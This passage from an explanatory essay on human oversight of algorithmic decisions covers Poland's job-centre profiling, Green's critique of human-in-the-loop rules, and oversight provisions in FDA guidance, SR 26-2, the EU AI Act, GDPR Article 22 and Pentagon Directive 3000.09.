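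Counsellors could reasonably have spent more time on each person. Another 15 minutes with each of 234 people would have taken a counsellor about 58 hours, or a week and a half, and the result could affect someone's access to training for months. But longer interviews would not have corrected the scoring rules. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, since it made single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to end up in the lowest group. People also could not appeal their classification. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government had set out the data it used in the wrong kind of legal act, and the government then decided to scrap the system by December 2019.

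### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Green thinks rules that require human oversight can not only fail to help but also do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and found that they assumed people could correct algorithms' mistakes. In his view, most of the evidence shows that people can't do so reliably. He cites police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also cites American judges who often overruled recommendations to release defendants, in ways that increased racial disparities.

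If people can't provide the protection, he argues, requiring them to do so makes a bad system look safe. An agency that would otherwise have to fix or abandon its software can keep using it because somebody signs off on each decision. And when the software causes harm, the blame can fall on that person instead of the managers who bought it.

Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld defendant Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that a warning to judges is not enough protection if it does.

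He proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would still keep people involved in decisions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. It could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved its case.

The best reply is that many of the failures come from how organisations set up the work rather than from fixed human limits. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, identifies policy, organisation, professional practice and technology as influences on how staff supervise software, and criticises earlier research for concentrating on people's mental limitations. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught automated errors, and evidence that training people on such errors can help. Green himself mentions a child welfare office in Pennsylvania where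 staff overruled many of an algorithm's mistakes. MASAI shows that people and software can work well together at very large scale when researchers design and test the arrangement.

That reply shows that human oversight can work, but it doesn't answer most of Green's argument. MASAI's researchers measured the results before recommending the method for general use, which is what he wants agencies to do. Poland introduced its system nationwide, gave counsellors about five minutes per person, and could still say that a human made the final decision. A rule that only requires a person to be present would treat the two cases alike.

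Gathering evidence and holding a public review, as Green proposes, could take months or years, and the existing process, which might be worse, would stay in place meanwhile. Armed forces and intelligence agencies could not publish everything a review would need. An agency that cannot wait for a full study could still plant some errors during a short pilot and count how many its reviewers catch. The EDPS takes a similar position to Green's on flawed software, arguing that oversight should "complement, not compensate for" a system's weaknesses. It gives the example of Watson for Oncology, whose providers expected cancer doctors to catch unsafe recommendations, though many lacked the time or knowledge to challenge them.

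The table lists the practices roughly in order of how strong the evidence for them is.

| Practice | Main error it addresses | Evidence | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing by risk | Reviewers spend too little time on risky cases | Strong in mammography, from a large randomised trial; little elsewhere | Saves about 44% of readings |
| Random audits | Misses that nobody flagged | Strong statistical case; weak for very rare errors | A tenth of inspections at the port |
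| Deciding before seeing advice | Automation bias | Moderate, mostly from online experiments | A full human decision in every case |
| A second person | One reviewer's oversights | Moderate; long use in screening, but two readers share some misses | About double, plus time to settle disagreements |
| Planted tests | Inattention | Moderate for rare targets; little on reviewing AI | About 1% of inspections at the port |
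| Automatic stops | Fast, repeated faults | Limited, from cases such as Knight; mixed for market halts | None until a stop, then everyone waits |
| Returning outcomes | Misplaced trust or distrust | Limited and indirect | Minutes per case, after a wait of up to years |
| Limits before use | Use in untested conditions | Limited, mostly from past failures | Weeks beforehand, little per case |
| Records | Errors that nobody can trace | Limited; one-sided records may deter overrides | Seconds if automatic, minutes if written |
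| Appeals | Wrong decisions against individuals | Limited; misses people who don't complain | Hours per appeal, usually after the harm |

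## What do laws and regulators require?

Few laws require an organisation to show, as Green proposes, that its reviewers actually catch mistakes. The main American and European rules are instead based on whether a person could check a system's output, or whether experts have tested the system. They differ most over what should happen when there is no time to check.

### Medical advice that a doctor can review

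In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence that it is safe and effective before a company sells it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January. The software must meet four criteria:

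1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a professional's decision or makes recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

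Software that reads mammograms fails the first criterion, even if doctors can see how it reached its results. For the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the software, what data they used and how it performed in tests, and that the software flag missing patient information. Doctors don't have to follow every calculation, so a machine-learning model can qualify. But one of the FDA's examples, a tool that suggests what to do after a mammogram, fails partly because doctors can't see which variables most influenced its advice.

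Software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet the fourth criterion, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and test results can be exempt from device regulation, but not if it uses the same information to predict trouble in the next 24 hours. A sepsis alarm is also a device, and the Epic model's alerts seem to fall into this category.

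Software that fails the criteria stays under the rules for devices rather than being banned, so the developer may have to satisfy the FDA before selling it. In effect, the FDA wants someone to have tested the software beforehand when a doctor has no time to check its advice.

The previous guidance, from 2022, excluded time-critical software under the third criterion. It also expected software to offer a list of options, even when only one made sense. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

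Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) calls the FDA's activity that week "a significant shift", while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sees no fundamental move towards deregulation. They differ partly because Sheppard Mullin also counts new guidance on wellness products and the withdrawal of a third document. Covington seems to be right about urgent decisions. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the FDA only moved the time-critical exclusion to the fourth criterion, though many readers thought it had dropped the exclusion.

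The exclusion has two weaknesses. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper. Newer experiments give much better evidence that people over-rely on advice, though the evidence that time pressure makes this worse is mixed. The FDA also doesn't define "time-critical". It rules out a 24-hour prediction and accepts a 90-day prediction of deaths after a lung transplant, but FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that developers can't tell where the cutoff is.

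The exemption also depends on what the developer intends the software to let doctors do, so the software can still qualify even if busy doctors accept every recommendation without reading the reasons.

The FDA has not yet settled how to regulate generative AI. The discussion paper it published in August 2026 changes no rules. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the proposals. The FDA suggests ranking software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, for instance by having clinicians regularly review a sample of outputs. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA has been reluctant to make that trade in practice, although earlier guidance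 allowed it. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments on the discussion paper.

### Effective challenge in banks

American bank regulators put more weight on testing the model than on reviewing each output. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced guidance from 2011. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

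Under the guidance, banks should subject their models to "effective challenge", which means objective experts examine a model critically and get it changed if necessary. The experts need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough influence to make the bank act. These requirements resemble the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for human oversight, but apply to people who study the model throughout its life. Suppose an expert finds that a credit model underrates self-employed applicants. If she gets it corrected, she may help thousands of people whose files a loan officer would have had only a minute each to read.

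Banks should also compare a model's outputs with what happened, and consider changing the model if its performance falls outside thresholds they set themselves. They can make this comparison for the loans they made, but not for the applicants they refused. Where experts can't easily assess the theory behind a model, they can use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. A bank that buys a model may never see its code, but the regulators still expect someone to validate the model.

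A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the need is urgent, the bank may start earlier, but it should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected by them, and add controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. During a sudden wave of payment fraud, for example, a bank might let an unvalidated model place a reversible one-hour hold on suspicious payments so that staff can check them, but not let it close anyone's account.

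The guidance is not enforceable in itself. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if the bank manages its models so poorly that it engages in unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them.

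Oddly, the exclusion means that the guidance covers a conventional credit score, which a bank can compare with repayments, but not a chatbot's written summary of an applicant's finances, which is much harder to test. The regulators can reasonably defend this, because methods for checking numerical estimates may suit written analysis badly, but the same difficulty is a reason to write other guidance soon. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which issued the guidance jointly with other agencies, said in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future" (*Model Risk Management*, 2026).

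### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess job applicants or borrowers, many that police use, and those that serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

The current text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

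- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system to ensure its overseers have competence, training, authority and support, as *EU AI Act human oversight* explains. In principle, this addresses much of what went wrong in Polish job centres.

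Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and so neglects how design and working conditions cause automation bias. It also argues that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. Awareness may not help much, since physicians trained to evaluate AI critically still did worse when its advice contained planted errors.

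The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The exception can remove the extra check where people may need it most, because a mistaken match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

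These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment, employment and law enforcement among the uses covered from 2027, and medical devices among those covered from 2028.

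A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. AI intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This exemption spares companies from rebuilding products they have already sold, but it may also discourage major improvements, because they would bring the whole system under the new rules.

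The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support it, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

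In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for an organisation to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

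That argument left a gap in the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA did not have to give the woman this information, and the lender did not have it.

The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judgment that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* says the court read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody complains. The judges left the German court to decide whether national law gave SCHUFA a valid exception.

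The court considered the score's practical effect, much as the EDPS does with quasi-automation. Its ruling does not make credit scores illegal, and it leaves open how strongly a lender may rely on one. A high rate of agreement between the score and the lender's decisions is not enough to show whether the lender relies on it too strongly. It would be more informative to check how often the lender changes its answer when an applicant with a low score offers strong evidence that she can repay. If it almost never does, the score effectively determines the decision.

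### Weapons and the software that advises on them

The January 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department must test the weapons in realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily and switch functions on and off.

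The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development begins and again before the forces use them. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, does not need this approval.

The directive also exempts supervised autonomous weapons from senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Air-defence batteries such as the Patriot are the usual example. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The exemption makes sense when a missile is seconds from impact, but the Patriots' mistakes in 2003 show why testing in crowded skies matters even more when operators have so little time.

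The directive covers a weapon that finds and ranks targets for its operator as semi-autonomous. On a plain reading, it does not cover Maven, which is not a weapon because it only proposes targets that people may attack with many different weapons. Senior officials would normally have to approve a drone that picks its own targets twice, but the directive does not require their approval for a platform that suggests a thousand targets in a day. The law of war still requires commanders to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, but the directive probably gave nobody a duty to resolve the warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

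Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress, though a law passed in December 2023 requires him to notify Congress within 30 days. Anyone relying on the 2023 terms should check for a later version.

### Should the law set numbers?

The rules take very different approaches to the same problems:

| Rule | If time is short | What people must be able to understand | Who or what checks |
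|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | The software loses its exemption | The basis for each recommendation | The health professional |
| SR 26-2 | A bank may use the model before validation, with added controls | The model's design and limitations | Independent experts, and comparison with outcomes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No special rule | The system's limits and its output | An overseer; two people for some biometric matches |
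| GDPR, Article 22 | No special rule | The logic involved in the decision | A person, if the individual asks |
| Directive 3000.09 | Some defensive weapons skip senior review | The weapon's controls and status | Testers, operators and, for some weapons, senior officials |

None of these documents sets an acceptable error rate or a minimum time for review. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which providers must declare, and SR 26-2 lets each bank choose its own thresholds. The Pentagon's directive does not define how much human judgement is appropriate.

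Vague terms let an organisation decide that whatever it already does is enough. In Poland's job centres, a legal minimum length for interviews would have given auditors something to check. Clear limits would also help companies treat similar products alike. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for objective criteria in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), because without them manufacturers may classify similar devices differently and FDA reviewers will have no common standard.

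But a single numerical limit can easily require the wrong thing. A law that allowed at most one flag in ten to be false would force the port to stop using software that saves it almost 4,000 units a day. A minimum for overall accuracy would be no better, since the port could meet it by releasing every container. The Chamber likewise wants the FDA to consider both kinds of error in medical software, which can do harm by sending too many or too few patients to hospital.

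Sharp limits also encourage people to design around them. The Chamber warns about this too, even though it wants objective criteria. If the FDA turned its 24-hour example into a fixed boundary, a developer could avoid review by predicting a patient's risk over 25 hours.

Although a minimum review time is a simple rule, it is hard to make useful. If the port had to spend ten minutes reviewing each of the day's 543 flags, it would need 12 officers on eight-hour shifts. Officers could satisfy the rule by leaving each file open while they did something else. Even conscientious officers would gain little from the required time if the file lacked the evidence they needed, as in Robodebt.

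A limit on errors also needs a test that can show whether a system meets it. Suppose the law allowed software to miss at most 10% of dangerous containers and required 95% confidence that it met the limit. To pass a test with 100 dummy weapons, the software could miss no more than four. Software with a true miss rate of 5%, half the limit, would fail that test more than half the time. With 500 dummies, it would pass more than 99% of the time. Lawmakers would therefore have to set the size of the test along with the limit, and for rare events there may never be enough cases for such a test.

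These difficulties are a stronger argument against a single error rate for all uses than against numerical rules in general. The AI Act's requirement for two people is a numerical rule, and an inspector can easily check compliance. Regulators could also set error limits for narrow tasks with many known outcomes, such as screening for a particular disease. For other tasks, the law could require an organisation to set its own limit for each kind of error before using a system, and to let an independent body compare the results with those limits. That would make SR 26-2's advice about thresholds mandatory. The organisation could still choose lenient limits, but it would have to defend them to a regulator, and in most civilian uses it could also publish them.
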